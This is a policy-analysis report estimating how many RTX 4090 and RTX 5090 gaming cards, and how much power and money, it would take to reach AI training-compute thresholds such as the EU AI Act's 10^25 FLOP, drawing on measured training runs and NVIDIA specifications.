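# How many consumer GPUs it takes to reach a regulatory training-compute threshold

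## Training compute, legal thresholds and the formula for counting cards

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Some laws set a training-compute threshold, above which certain rules apply. In the European Union, developers take on extra duties when a model's training exceeds 10^25 operations. Lawmakers in California and New York set the threshold at 10^26.

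Developers of the largest models reach these totals with many thousands of data-center chips, such as NVIDIA's H100. Gaming cards, such as NVIDIA's RTX 4090, are graphics processors sold to consumers. They do the same kind of arithmetic more slowly, and no government keeps a register of who owns them. Enough gaming cards, running for long enough, would reach any threshold. People who draft such rules have reason to care how many cards that takes, because needing only a few hundred would create a loophole, while needing hundreds of thousands would make gaming cards a minor concern.

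Governments count compute partly because it is practical to do so. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that data, algorithms and trained models are hard to control because they are easy to copy, whereas computing hardware is physical, measurable and made by a very concentrated supply chain. Large training runs are also hard to miss, since they often need thousands of specialized chips in one big, power-hungry data center. This argument is about data-center hardware. Sastry and colleagues define "AI chips" as high-end data-center chips only, and they recommend that governments leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone. Gaming cards mostly fall into the category they would exempt, although they trace the start of modern deep learning, around 2010 to 2012, to researchers who began training neural networks on graphics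 processors.

### FLOP and FLOP/s

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and for very large or very small values. FLOP count the total work done, while FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures speed. The two are easy to confuse because manufacturers print speeds as "FLOPS" or "TFLOPS", where the final S means "per second" and not a plural. One teraFLOPS (TFLOPS) is 10^12 FLOP/s.

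A chip that sustains 10^14 FLOP/s for a day (86,400 seconds) performs 8.64 × 10^18 FLOP. The thresholds for models are all set in total FLOP, so a card's speed alone doesn't place it above or below one. A single card would pass any of them if it ran long enough, but the higher ones would take thousands of years.

### Six operations per parameter per token

Developers rarely count operations one by one. They estimate the training compute of a language model from two numbers:

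training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Tokens are the pieces of text, usually words or parts of words, that the model processes during training.

The six is the number of FLOP that training takes per parameter for each token. To predict what comes next, the computer multiplies each parameter by one incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP. Training then works backward from the error in the prediction. For each parameter, the computer calculates how a small change would have altered the error, and it also passes the error back to the previous layer. Each of these two steps takes one multiplication and one addition, so together they add 4 FLOP. Adjusting the parameters adds almost nothing, because the computer does it once for a whole batch of tokens, often millions of them.

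Training a small model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes an estimated 6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^10) = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. To reach 10^25 FLOP, a developer would need roughly 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens.

The rule is approximate. It leaves out attention, the part of a language model that compares tokens with one another, which takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, only those active parameters count. Text used twice in training counts twice. Reinforcement learning needs a separate calculation because it also uses compute to generate the text the model learns from. For ordinary pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, the rule's errors are usually small compared with the factor of ten between thresholds.

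### Five thresholds

Five round numbers matter for gaming cards, some of them law and some only proposals:

- 10^22 FLOP is the lower line in a treaty that AI safety researchers have proposed. Above it, governments would monitor training.
- 10^23 FLOP is the European Commission's rough guide to which models count as "general-purpose" under the EU's AI Act.
- 10^24 FLOP is the upper line in the same proposed treaty, above which nobody could train a model at all.
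- 10^25 FLOP is the level at which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk".
- 10^26 FLOP is the level at which California's and New York's laws on frontier models start to apply. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, had the same figure.

### The formula and the cautious rate

The number of cards follows from one division:

cards = threshold ÷ (peak speed × utilization × share of time online × seconds)

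Peak speed is the FLOP/s a chip could reach if its arithmetic units were never idle. In practice, they always spend some time waiting for data from memory or other cards. Utilization, called model FLOPs utilization (MFU) in papers, is the share of peak speed that a training run turns into useful model arithmetic. The share of time online is close to 1 in a well-run building and can be far lower for cards in people's homes. The number of seconds is the length of the run.

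An RTX 4090 has a peak speed of 165.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. If utilization is 40%, about what developers report for large runs on data-center chips, the card does 6.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s of useful work, which can serve as a cautious rate. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so one card running nonstop for a year (a card-year) produces about 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would therefore take about 4,800 card-years.

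Card-years are proportional to training compute, so the other thresholds can be found by scaling. At the cautious rate, 10^22 FLOP takes about 5 card-years, 10^23 about 48, 10^24 about 480 and 10^26 about 48,000. The small model with 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP would take one card three weeks. Halving the time doubles the number of cards needed, so 4,800 cards for a year do the same work as 9,600 for half a year. More cards are also needed if they are offline part of the time. Reaching 10^23 FLOP in 100 days takes about 175 cards running continuously, or 350 that are each available half the time.

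The cautious rate assumes a low speed per card, which raises the number of cards needed and may make gaming cards look like less of a problem for a threshold than they are. For a regulator worried about untracked hardware, the prudent assumption is a higher speed. Puro-2B, a small language model, was trained on RTX 5090s at about 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s per card in the 8-bit format FP8, three times the cautious rate. At that speed, 10^25 FLOP takes about 1,600 card-years.

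The formula also doesn't account for whether the cards can train the model. Standard training methods need roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the parameter itself, its latest correction and the running averages that steer later corrections. The 24 gigabytes on an RTX 4090 would therefore hold a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, with no room left for intermediate results. For anything bigger, the developer has to spread the model over many cards or move parts of it in and out of the computer's main memory. Cards that share a model have to wait for each other, which lowers utilization. The 40% utilization figure is therefore the least certain number in the calculation, and it becomes less certain with larger models and slower connections between cards.

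### What the cards can do

The peak speeds below are NVIDIA's own figures, in teraFLOPS. The figures for its last three top gaming cards come from a 2025 white paper, *NVIDIA RTX Blackwell GPU Architecture*, and those for the H100 come from the H100 product page. The H100 figures are for the SXM version, the model for large servers.

| | RTX 3090 | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 | H100 SXM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
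| BF16, dense, 32-bit sums | 71.2 | 165.2 | 209.5 | about 990 |
| FP8, dense, 32-bit sums | no FP8 | 330.3 | 419 | 1,979 |
| FP8, dense, 16-bit sums | no FP8 | 660.6 | 838 | 1,979 |
| Memory | 24 GB | 24 GB | 32 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | 936 | 1,008 | 1,792 | 3,350 |
| Maximum power | 350 W | 450 W | 575 W | 700 W |
| Share of an H100 in BF16 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 1 |

The RTX 4090 is more than twice as fast as the RTX 3090 in BF16. The RTX 5090 is only 27% faster than the RTX 4090 and draws 28% more power, so it does no more work per unit of electricity. At peak, an H100 does nearly four times as much BF16 arithmetic per joule as the RTX 4090 or RTX 5090. These ratings are for the card or chip alone and exclude the power used by the rest of the computer and its cooling.

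The H100 can also exchange data with other GPUs faster than the RTX 5090 can, an advantage that a count of FLOP/s doesn't measure. NVIDIA's own links give the H100 900 gigabytes per second, compared with 128 over PCIe Gen5, the standard slot inside a computer. NVIDIA lists only the PCIe connection for the RTX 5090.

### Reading the advertised figures

The product pages don't display the table's numbers prominently. The H100 page lists a BF16 speed of 1,979 teraFLOPS, twice the figure in the table, with an asterisk. According to the *H100* page in the University of Tübingen's computing cluster documentation, the starred values are "with sparsity", and the values without it are half as large.

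NVIDIA lists both a dense and a sparse speed for its gaming cards, separated by a slash. The sparse figure assumes that two of every four neighboring parameters are zero, which lets the chip skip them and finish in half the time. Developers can sometimes prune a finished model into that pattern, but a model in ordinary training doesn't have it, so the dense figure applies here.

The number of bits matters just as much. NVIDIA advertises the RTX 5090 with 3,352 "AI TOPS" (trillions of operations per second), which is its speed with sparsity in FP4, a 4-bit format. NVIDIA presents FP4 as a way to shrink models so that they run on smaller cards, and its example is an image generator that has already been trained. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* instead compares the RTX 5090 with the RTX 4090 in FP8. It gives 1,676 teraFLOPS against 1,321, a 27% increase, the same as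 in BF16. Both FP8 figures include sparsity.

The last trap is that a gaming card's speed depends on how precisely it adds. Training consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which means adding up long lists of products. The chip can keep the running total in 16 or 32 bits. In the 16-bit format FP16, a total of 2,048 doesn't change when the chip adds 1, because the format can't represent 2,049 and rounds back down. Such losses build up over thousands of additions, so developers usually prefer 32-bit sums for training, which halve the speed on gaming cards. The RTX 4090 reaches 330.3 teraFLOPS in FP16 with 16-bit sums and 165.2 with 32-bit sums. For BF16, NVIDIA lists only the speed with 32-bit sums. The H100 is no slower with 32-bit sums, and its product page lists a single speed for each format.

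Here is how the RTX 5090's 3,352 shrinks to a number that fits ordinary training:

- without sparsity, 1,676;
- in FP8 instead of FP4, 838, as long as the sums stay in 16 bits;
- with 32-bit sums, 419;
- in BF16, 209.5.

The advertised figure is sixteen times the one in the table. At 40% utilization, 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,800 card-years on RTX 5090s in BF16. Putting the advertised figure into the formula gives fewer than 240, which would wrongly suggest that a modest roomful of gaming computers could cross the EU's threshold in a year. Not all of the difference is marketing. Puro-2B demonstrates that FP8 training works, and if FP4 training became routine on gaming cards, the dense peak would be eight times the BF16 one. The remaining factor of two comes from sparsity and is the first part to discard.

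### A sixth of an H100, or a third

Proposals for tracking hardware often use H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would give the same computing speed. An H100 runs at about 990 teraFLOPS in BF16. An RTX 4090 runs at 165.2 teraFLOPS in BF16, a sixth of that speed. When it accumulates sums in 16 bits, it reaches a third of an H100's speed in either FP16 or FP8.

An RTX 4090 can defensibly be counted as either a sixth or a third of an H100, but the drafters of a rule have to choose one. The sixth better matches how most developers train, while the third describes what the card can do if less precise sums are acceptable. A limit stated only in "H100-equivalents" is ambiguous, because it allows twice as many RTX 4090s if each counts as a sixth rather than a third. The drafters can fix this by specifying the number format, dense operation and the precision of the sums.

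NVIDIA's own documents give different FP8 speeds for the RTX 4090 with 32-bit sums. The earlier white paper, *NVIDIA Ada GPU Architecture*, lists 660.6 teraFLOPS for both 16-bit and 32-bit sums, which would make the card a third as fast as an H100 in FP8. The 2025 white paper halves the 32-bit figure to 330.3, or a sixth of the H100's speed. It includes a notice that it replaces all earlier specifications, so 330.3 is the figure to use. A higher FP8 speed for the RTX 4090 in an older analysis may come from the earlier table.

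A ratio of one third can also come from mistakenly dividing the RTX 4090's BF16 speed with sparsity, 330.4 teraFLOPS, by the H100's dense speed. The opposite mistake, dividing the RTX 4090's dense speed by the H100's speed with sparsity, gives a twelfth.

Performing 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilization takes about 800 chip-years on H100s and 4,800 on RTX 4090s. Assuming equal utilization favors the RTX 4090, because its smaller memory and slower connections would lower its utilization.

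### The newest card on sale

These counts go out of date when a faster card appears. In Tom's Hardware's *GPU price tracking 2026*, last updated on December 3, 2026, the RTX 50 series is still NVIDIA's newest generation, and the RTX 5090 is the fastest card launched in it. *Nvidia's next-gen RTX 60 GPUs might not be released until 2028* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a prominent leaker's claim that the next generation might not arrive until 2028, with gaming taking second place to data-center products. A leak is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with how tight supply has become.

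The RTX 5090 has become hard to get, and for now its supply may limit the size of a pool of new gaming cards. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly halts GeForce RTX 5090 production* relayed a report that NVIDIA had stopped making the card to free capacity for AI and professional chips, along with a rumor that a 24-gigabyte RTX 5080 would become the new gaming flagship. NVIDIA denies that it has stopped making the RTX 5090. According to Lilly (2026), in *Is The GeForce RTX 5090 Really Discontinued?*, senior vice president Jeff Fisher confirmed in October that the card remains in the range, though high demand and competition from AI data centers keep it scarce. The rumored RTX 5080 would not reduce any of the card counts if it kept the existing model's chip, which reaches 112.6 teraFLOPS in dense BF16, little more than half the speed of an RTX 5090.

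## Puro-2B and LLMQ: measured training speed on gaming cards

The best evidence for how fast gaming cards train comes from *Puro-2B*, in which Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University trained a language model from scratch using only RTX 5090s. The model has about 2 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The run took 22,514 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one card working for an hour) over 17.6 days, at a cost the group put at about $6,900. The model averages 57.8 on 15 tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning and knowledge, which places it between two models of similar size that Alibaba released in 2024, Qwen2-1.5B at 55.1 and Qwen2.5-1.5B at 60.7.

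### Why the team chose gaming cards

Luo and colleagues chose gaming cards mainly for their price. They put an RTX 5090 at $0.31 an hour, against $4.00 to rent an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The H200 is nearly five times as fast in BF16 but costs thirteen times as much, so the gaming card does about 2.7 times as much arithmetic per dollar. Policy and cost also kept the team from using NVIDIA's newest data-center chips, and the model was small enough to train on RTX 5090s despite their limited memory and slow connections.

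The two prices aren't quite comparable. The H200 price is a market rent, but NVIDIA's license terms leave almost no public rental market for the RTX 5090, so the team estimated that card's price itself by spreading hardware and electricity costs over five years. The $6,900 also covers only card time in the final run, not data preparation, trial runs, failed runs, staff, storage or networking. An investment firm also donated computing time. A group starting from nothing would pay a good deal more, though probably still far less than the roughly $200,000 or more that the team estimates it would cost to reproduce some comparable open models on H100s.

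### The cluster

Each server held eight gaming cards. The team used 24 cards for the first 439 billion tokens and 96 for the remaining 960 billion. The servers formed a computing cluster, exchanging data at 400 gigabits per second over InfiniBand, a data-center network.

NVIDIA's driver blocks direct transfers between gaming cards in the same server, so data has to pass through the computer's main memory. The team ran a modified driver that allows direct transfers, which raised the one-way speed between cards from 31.5 to 56 gigabytes per second. A further change let the cards exchange data directly with the network adapter, increasing the speed at which 24 cards combined their results from 8.9 to 19.9 gigabytes per second. The same training recipe also runs on NVIDIA's standard driver, but with slower communication.

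The team also divided the work so that the cards had little data to send. In the first phase, it split each copy of the model between two cards, one holding the earlier layers and the other the later ones. With this method, called pipeline parallelism, the cards pass on only the intermediate results at the point where the model is split. Twelve pairs worked on different text and combined their corrections after each batch, which is called data parallelism. The second phase used 24 copies, each on four cards. The team avoided tensor parallelism, which splits every layer across several cards and makes them exchange data many times per batch.

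### From GPU-hours to a speed per card

The speed follows from the totals:

- 6 × (2 × 10^9 parameters) × (1.4 × 10^12 tokens) = 1.68 × 10^22 FLOP
- 22,514 hours × 3,600 seconds = 8.1 × 10^7 card-seconds
- 1.68 × 10^22 ÷ (8.1 × 10^7) = 2.07 × 10^14 FLOP/s per card

The total is already above the 10^22 line in the proposed treaty, and about 600 times below the EU's 10^25.

Two corrections to the factor of six nearly cancel. The model's input embedding, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers, holds about 0.31 billion parameters. The computer only looks up one row of this table per token, so these parameters add almost no arithmetic. Without them, the rule gives 10.3 billion FLOP per token instead of 12 billion. The rule also leaves out attention. For a model that looks only at earlier tokens, attention takes about 6 × layers × text length × width, or 6 × 28 × 4,096 × 2,048 = 1.4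 billion FLOP per token. The corrected total is 11.7 billion FLOP per token, which makes the speed 2.02 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

The team's logs show a median of 238 teraFLOPS per card in the first phase and 192 in the second, for an average of 204 when weighted by GPU-hours. All three estimates round to 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, the measured FP8 rate.

### Why 73% utilization is about half of peak

The RTX 5090's dense FP8 peak with 32-bit sums is 419 teraFLOPS, so 204 teraFLOPS is 49% of it. Luo and colleagues state a utilization of about 73%. Both figures are right, but they are calculated from different speeds and different peaks.

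Only 72% of the arithmetic in Puro-2B's training ran in FP8. The output layer and attention stayed in BF16, where the card's peak is half as high. A card that was never idle would therefore average

1 ÷ (0.72 ÷ 419 + 0.28 ÷ 209.5) ≈ 327 teraFLOPS.

The first phase reached 238 of those 327 teraFLOPS, which is the 73%. The second phase, which used most of the GPU-hours, reached 59%, and the whole run reached about 62%. The mixed peak is a fair way to judge how busy the software kept the cards, but it can mislead anyone estimating how many cards are needed, because multiplying 73% by the FP8 peak gives 306 teraFLOPS, about 50% more than the run achieved.

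The figure fell from 73% to 59% when more cards shared the same work. The team quadrupled the number of cards but kept the batch at about 6.3 million tokens, so each card had a quarter as much to do before it had to exchange corrections with the others. The recorded speeds imply that a batch took about 13 seconds on 24 cards and 4 seconds on 96, so four times the cards gave 3.2 times the speed.

The measured rate is about three times the cautious one. The newer card contributes a factor of 1.27, while using FP8 for most of the work and reaching 62% utilization instead of 40% contribute a factor of 1.56 each.

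FP8 reduces quality only slightly, at least at this size. The team trained five smaller models in both formats and found that the loss from FP8 was equivalent to wasting 2% of the compute. At 1.7 billion parameters, FP8 made training 36% faster.

### LLMQ: larger models in one computer

Models near the legal thresholds have far more than 2 billion parameters. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) presents software for training larger models on one to four cards in a single computer. One RTX 4090 trained a 7-billion-parameter model at 4,300 tokens per second, with 61% utilization. Four RTX 4090s trained a 14-billion-parameter model at 7,800 tokens per second (54% utilization) and a 32-billion-parameter model at 3,400 (51%).

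LLMQ calculates utilization much as the Tsinghua team does. It counts the operations in each number format, works out how long the card would take to do them at peak speed, and divides that by the actual time. For the 7-billion-parameter model, each token takes 39.2 billion operations in FP8 and 3.9 billion in BF16, so at 4,300 tokens per second the card was doing 1.85 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At six operations per parameter per token, the 14-billion and 32-billion models ran at about 1.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s per card. So an RTX 4090 also gets fairly close to the measured FP8 rate.

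The cautious rate looks low even without FP8. In pure BF16, LLMQ reached 71% utilization with the 7-billion-parameter model on one card and 65% with the 32-billion-parameter model on four cards.

Utilization figures depend on how accurate the official peak is, so speeds in FLOP/s are safer to compare. Schultheis and Alistarh found that the RTX 4090 exceeds its official peak by about 3% in a simple matrix test, while NVIDIA's L40S, a professional card, reached only three quarters of its own. That helps explain why four L40S cards show just 29% utilization on the 32-billion-parameter model, although they process more tokens per second than four RTX 4090s.

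A model that fits on a few cards may still take too long to train on them. A common yardstick for training text is 20 tokens per parameter, though many developers now use far more. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 7-billion-parameter model would take about a year to train on one RTX 4090, and the 32-billion-parameter model would take about six years on four. The LLMQ speeds for large models are throughput measurements. The longest pretraining run that Schultheis and Alistarh report was of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens. They also fine-tuned existing models of 7 and 14 billion parameters on school mathematics problems.

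### Fitting a large model into small memory

At 16 bytes per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model needs 512 gigabytes, and four RTX 4090s have 96 in total. Training also has to store activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass reuses. These alone can exceed a card's memory. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026; a different Luo, also at Tsinghua) gives a figure of 68 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model processing a single text of 16,000 tokens.

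Sharding deals with part of the problem by dividing the stored numbers among the cards. With four cards, each stores a quarter of the parameters and running averages and fetches the rest from the others as needed.

Offloading moves data into the computer's main memory, which is much larger and cheaper. At the extreme, the card holds only two layers at a time, the one it is working on and the next one, which is loading. This slows training only slightly as long as the arithmetic on a layer takes longer than the transfer of the next, so LLMQ runs many tokens through each layer before moving on. Schultheis and Alistarh also store the running averages in 16 bits instead of 32. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on an RTX 5060 Ti, a mid-range card with 16 gigabytes, keeping about 54 gigabytes of data in main memory. The card processed 1,400 tokens per second, or 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s.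 That is nearly the cautious rate, even though the card has about a third of the RTX 4090's speed.

Recomputation saves memory by discarding most activations and calculating them again during the backward pass. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MEPipe*, put the saving at 90% of activation memory and the added computation at 33%. Offloading activations to main memory is slower on an RTX 4090, where recalculating a layer is 2.4 to 5.8 times as fast as fetching its activations back. Utilization figures leave out the repeated computation, so the cards do more computation than the percentages suggest.

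### What the missing link costs

Without a direct link between them, gaming cards can spend much of their time waiting for data. With NVIDIA's standard communication library, four RTX 4090s trained LLMQ's 14-billion-parameter model at 4,300 tokens per second. Schultheis and Alistarh replaced the library's main transfers with plain memory copies, which run in the background while the card calculates, and the speed rose to 7,800. The same change made little difference on the L40S cards, which can send data to each other directly (9,500 against 9,900 tokens per second).

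Ordinary software lost 45% of the speed the hardware could deliver, and better software recovered nearly all of it. A single RTX 4090 trains the 14-billion-parameter model at about 2,000 tokens per second, and four together come within a few percent of four times that speed.

RoundPipe gets a similar result on eight cards by a different method. It keeps the model in main memory and sends each group of layers to the next card in turn, so no card is stuck with the slowest part of the model. Luo, Gao and colleagues found that speed rose almost in proportion to the number of cards, from one to eight, for models of up to 32 billion parameters. Eight RTX 4090s reached at least 76% of the speed of eight A800s (the version of the A100 data-center chip that NVIDIA made for China) running earlier software. RoundPipe also speeds up the A800s, by up to 47%, so the gaming cards would compare somewhat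 less well if both ran it.

Both programs are free to download. A rule shouldn't count on slow connections inside a computer to keep gaming cards inefficient.

### Clusters of RTX 4090s

Sun and colleagues provide the most useful measurements for larger models on more than one server. They connected 64 RTX 4090s in eight servers over InfiniBand at 100 gigabits per second, a quarter of the speed of Puro-2B's network. Training Llama models in 16-bit precision, they measured 112 teraFLOPS per card with 7 billion parameters, 116 with 13 billion and 102 with 34 billion. The 64 cards took about as long per batch as 32 A100s.

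The reported utilization for the 13-billion-parameter model is 35%, lower than LLMQ's because it is calculated against a different peak. The calculation uses 330 teraFLOPS, the card's peak with 16-bit sums, but the training used 32-bit sums, for which the peak is 165 teraFLOPS. Measured against that peak, utilization was 70%.

To make the measurements comparable, the table uses peak speeds with 32-bit accumulation for all of them. For entries marked "mostly FP8", the peak is weighted by the share of work in each format.

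| Source | Parameters | Cards | Format | TeraFLOPS per card | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo, Cui and colleagues, first phase | 2 billion | 24 RTX 5090 | mostly FP8 | 238 | 73% |
| Luo, Cui and colleagues, second phase | 2 billion | 96 RTX 5090 | mostly FP8 | 192 | 59% |
| Schultheis and Alistarh | 7 billion | 1 RTX 4090 | mostly FP8 | 185 | 61% |
| Schultheis and Alistarh | 32 billion | 4 RTX 4090 | mostly FP8 | about 160 | 51% |
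| Schultheis and Alistarh | 32 billion | 4 RTX 4090 | BF16 | about 106 | 65% |
| Sun and colleagues | 13 billion | 64 RTX 4090 | 16-bit | 116 | 70% |
| Sun and colleagues | 34 billion | 64 RTX 4090 | 16-bit | 102 | 61% |

### From tens to hundreds of billions of parameters

Training speed is well established for models of up to about 34 billion parameters. Three groups using different software each got more than 100 teraFLOPS from an RTX 4090 or RTX 5090, and speed fell only modestly as the models grew. But the figures for the larger models come from short tests. Sun and colleagues ran each configuration for 100 batches and averaged the last ten. Of the runs in the table, only Puro-2B was a complete pretraining run on more than a trillion tokens.

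A timing test can miss problems that appear in long runs. Schultheis and Alistarh warn that low-precision training often works in short runs and breaks down in longer ones. Puro-2B offers some reassurance, since it used FP8 from the first batch through 1.4 trillion tokens, but only for a model of 2 billion parameters. Hardware failures also matter more in long runs. Sun and colleagues estimate that a thousand RTX 4090s would lose less than 5% of their time to failures, but they base this on failure rates for A100s.

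The training speed for models with hundreds of billions of parameters is an extrapolation. The largest model trained in these experiments is Qwen3-235B, which Luo, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned on eight RTX 4090s. They used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, so their result is little evidence about pretraining such a model.

Larger model size alone plausibly won't severely reduce training speed. When a model gets wider, the data that one group of layers passes to the next grows in proportion to the width, while the arithmetic within a layer grows roughly with the square of the width. Communication between pipeline stages should therefore take a smaller share of the time. Luo, Gao and colleagues expect that RoundPipe could overlap such communication between servers with computation, though their experiments used one server at a time.

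A bigger model needs more cards per copy, and cards in a long pipeline sit idle while others finish their work. In a simple pipeline with S stages, processing a batch in M pieces, the idle share is (S − 1) ÷ (M + S − 1). With 16 stages, that is 19% for 64 pieces and 48% for 16. Developers can't keep adding pieces, because very large batches make training less effective, and every additional copy of the model takes a share of the same batch. MEPipe reduces the idle time by cutting each text into slices. Sun and colleagues used smaller batches on their 64 cards to imitate clusters of up to 2,048, and MEPipe's lead over the alternatives grew. That test reproduces the idle time of a cluster that size, but not its network.

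Luo, Cui and colleagues write that a larger model or cluster would need a new design for memory and communication. At their speed, 1,600 cards could reach 10^25 FLOP in a year, but that is about 17 times as many cards as they used, and the model would probably be around 50 times as large. The FP8 rate was measured on small models, so it is optimistic for very large ones. The cautious rate is about a third below the slowest cluster result in the table, which leaves some room for unmeasured losses.

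## The EU's 10^25 threshold: cards, power and money in a single building

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the Act classifies models with such capabilities as carrying systemic risk. The type of hardware makes no difference, so a model trained on gaming cards has the same legal status as one trained on H100s.

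### What the provider must do

The Act's duties fall on the provider, the company or person that puts a model on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. A developer can usually tell before training begins, because it can calculate the total compute from the number of parameters and the planned number of tokens. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research center, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to pretraining.

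The provider can argue in its notification that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones, or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a copy of the legal text, sets out four extra duties. The provider must:

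- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

Releasing the model as open source doesn't remove these duties. Most providers can show compliance by following a code of practice. A formal technical standard would give them a stronger legal presumption of compliance, but the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

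Enforcement began on August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a small group with little revenue, the maximum fine is therefore €15 million.

All of this applies only if the model reaches the EU market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) interprets that broadly. Building the model into the provider's own product or service counts as reaching the market, and the exception for purely internal uses doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The Act regulates models that people offer or use in the EU, but it doesn't require a permit to train one.

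The Commission also depends on providers to count their compute honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds the same reliance on self-reported figures across the compute rules it compares. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models include an annex on estimating training compute. A provider can estimate it from the model's parameters and training tokens, or multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, utilization and running time. The second method rearranges the card formula to solve for compute. A provider that trains on gaming cards therefore has the same duty to notify, but without a record of who owns the hardware, a regulator would find it harder to check the provider's figure or notice a missing one.

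### The review of the threshold

The threshold was still 10^25 in early December 2026. The European Commission's *Article 51* page shows the Act as of July 27, 2026, when a set of amendments took effect, and marks no change to the threshold. Those amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), mainly postponed and simplified other parts of the Act.

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without reopening the whole law. Article 51 requires it to do so when technological developments make a change necessary, but contains no formula for deciding when to change the threshold or by how much.

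The EU has been under pressure to change the threshold since at least July 2025, when Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their companies, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, based on an internal note. Two months later, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes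 the threshold as "currently under review", but the Commission doesn't appear to have published a draft of any new figure.

There are reasons to move the threshold in either direction. The Act targets models that match the most advanced ones, so the threshold has to rise as those models use more compute. But better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. That increase would multiply every card count below by ten.

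### The number of cards

A run of 100 days is a convenient length for comparison. At the cautious rate, the calculation is:

- 100 days × 86,400 seconds = 8.64 × 10^6 seconds
- (6.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s) × (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) = 5.7 × 10^20 FLOP per card
- 10^25 ÷ (5.7 × 10^20) ≈ 17,500 cards

The table repeats this for other speeds. The third row uses the slowest result Sun and colleagues measured on their 64-card cluster. The last row is for the B200, a newer NVIDIA data-center chip with a dense BF16 peak of about 2,250 teraFLOPS.

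| Chip and speed | FLOP/s per chip | Chips for 100 days | Chips for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090, BF16 at 20% utilization | 3.3 × 10^13 | 35,000 | 9,600 |
| RTX 4090, cautious rate (40%) | 6.6 × 10^13 | 17,500 | 4,800 |
| RTX 4090, slowest cluster result | 1.02 × 10^14 | 11,300 | 3,100 |
| RTX 5090, measured FP8 rate | 2 × 10^14 | 5,800 | 1,600 |
| H100, BF16 at 40% utilization | 4.0 × 10^14 | 2,900 | 800 |
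| B200, BF16 at 40% utilization | 9.0 × 10^14 | 1,300 | 350 |

At Puro-2B's unrounded speed, the run would take 5,600 cards for 100 days or about 1,500 for a year. Rounding changes the count far less than the choice of card, number format and utilization, which together account for the factor of six between the first row and the fourth.

Every row assumes the chips never stop. In practice, something in a cluster this size breaks every few hours. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 H100s in 2024, the run was still productive more than 90% of the time. Gaming cards might do worse, since manufacturers don't build them for months of continuous work in a packed server. A developer would therefore want at least 10% more cards than the table shows.

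### Power and electricity

An RTX 4090 draws up to 450 watts. Its share of the server around it (processors, memory, fans and network) might add 100 watts, and cooling and power conversion perhaps another 10%. That makes (450 + 100) × 1.1, or about 0.6 kilowatts per card. For 17,500 cards over 100 days:

- 17,500 × 0.6 kW = 10.5 MW
- 10.5 MW × 2,400 hours ≈ 25 GWh

Ten megawatts is small for a data center by current standards, but far more than an ordinary office building or warehouse uses. The electricity would supply roughly 7,000 European households for a year.

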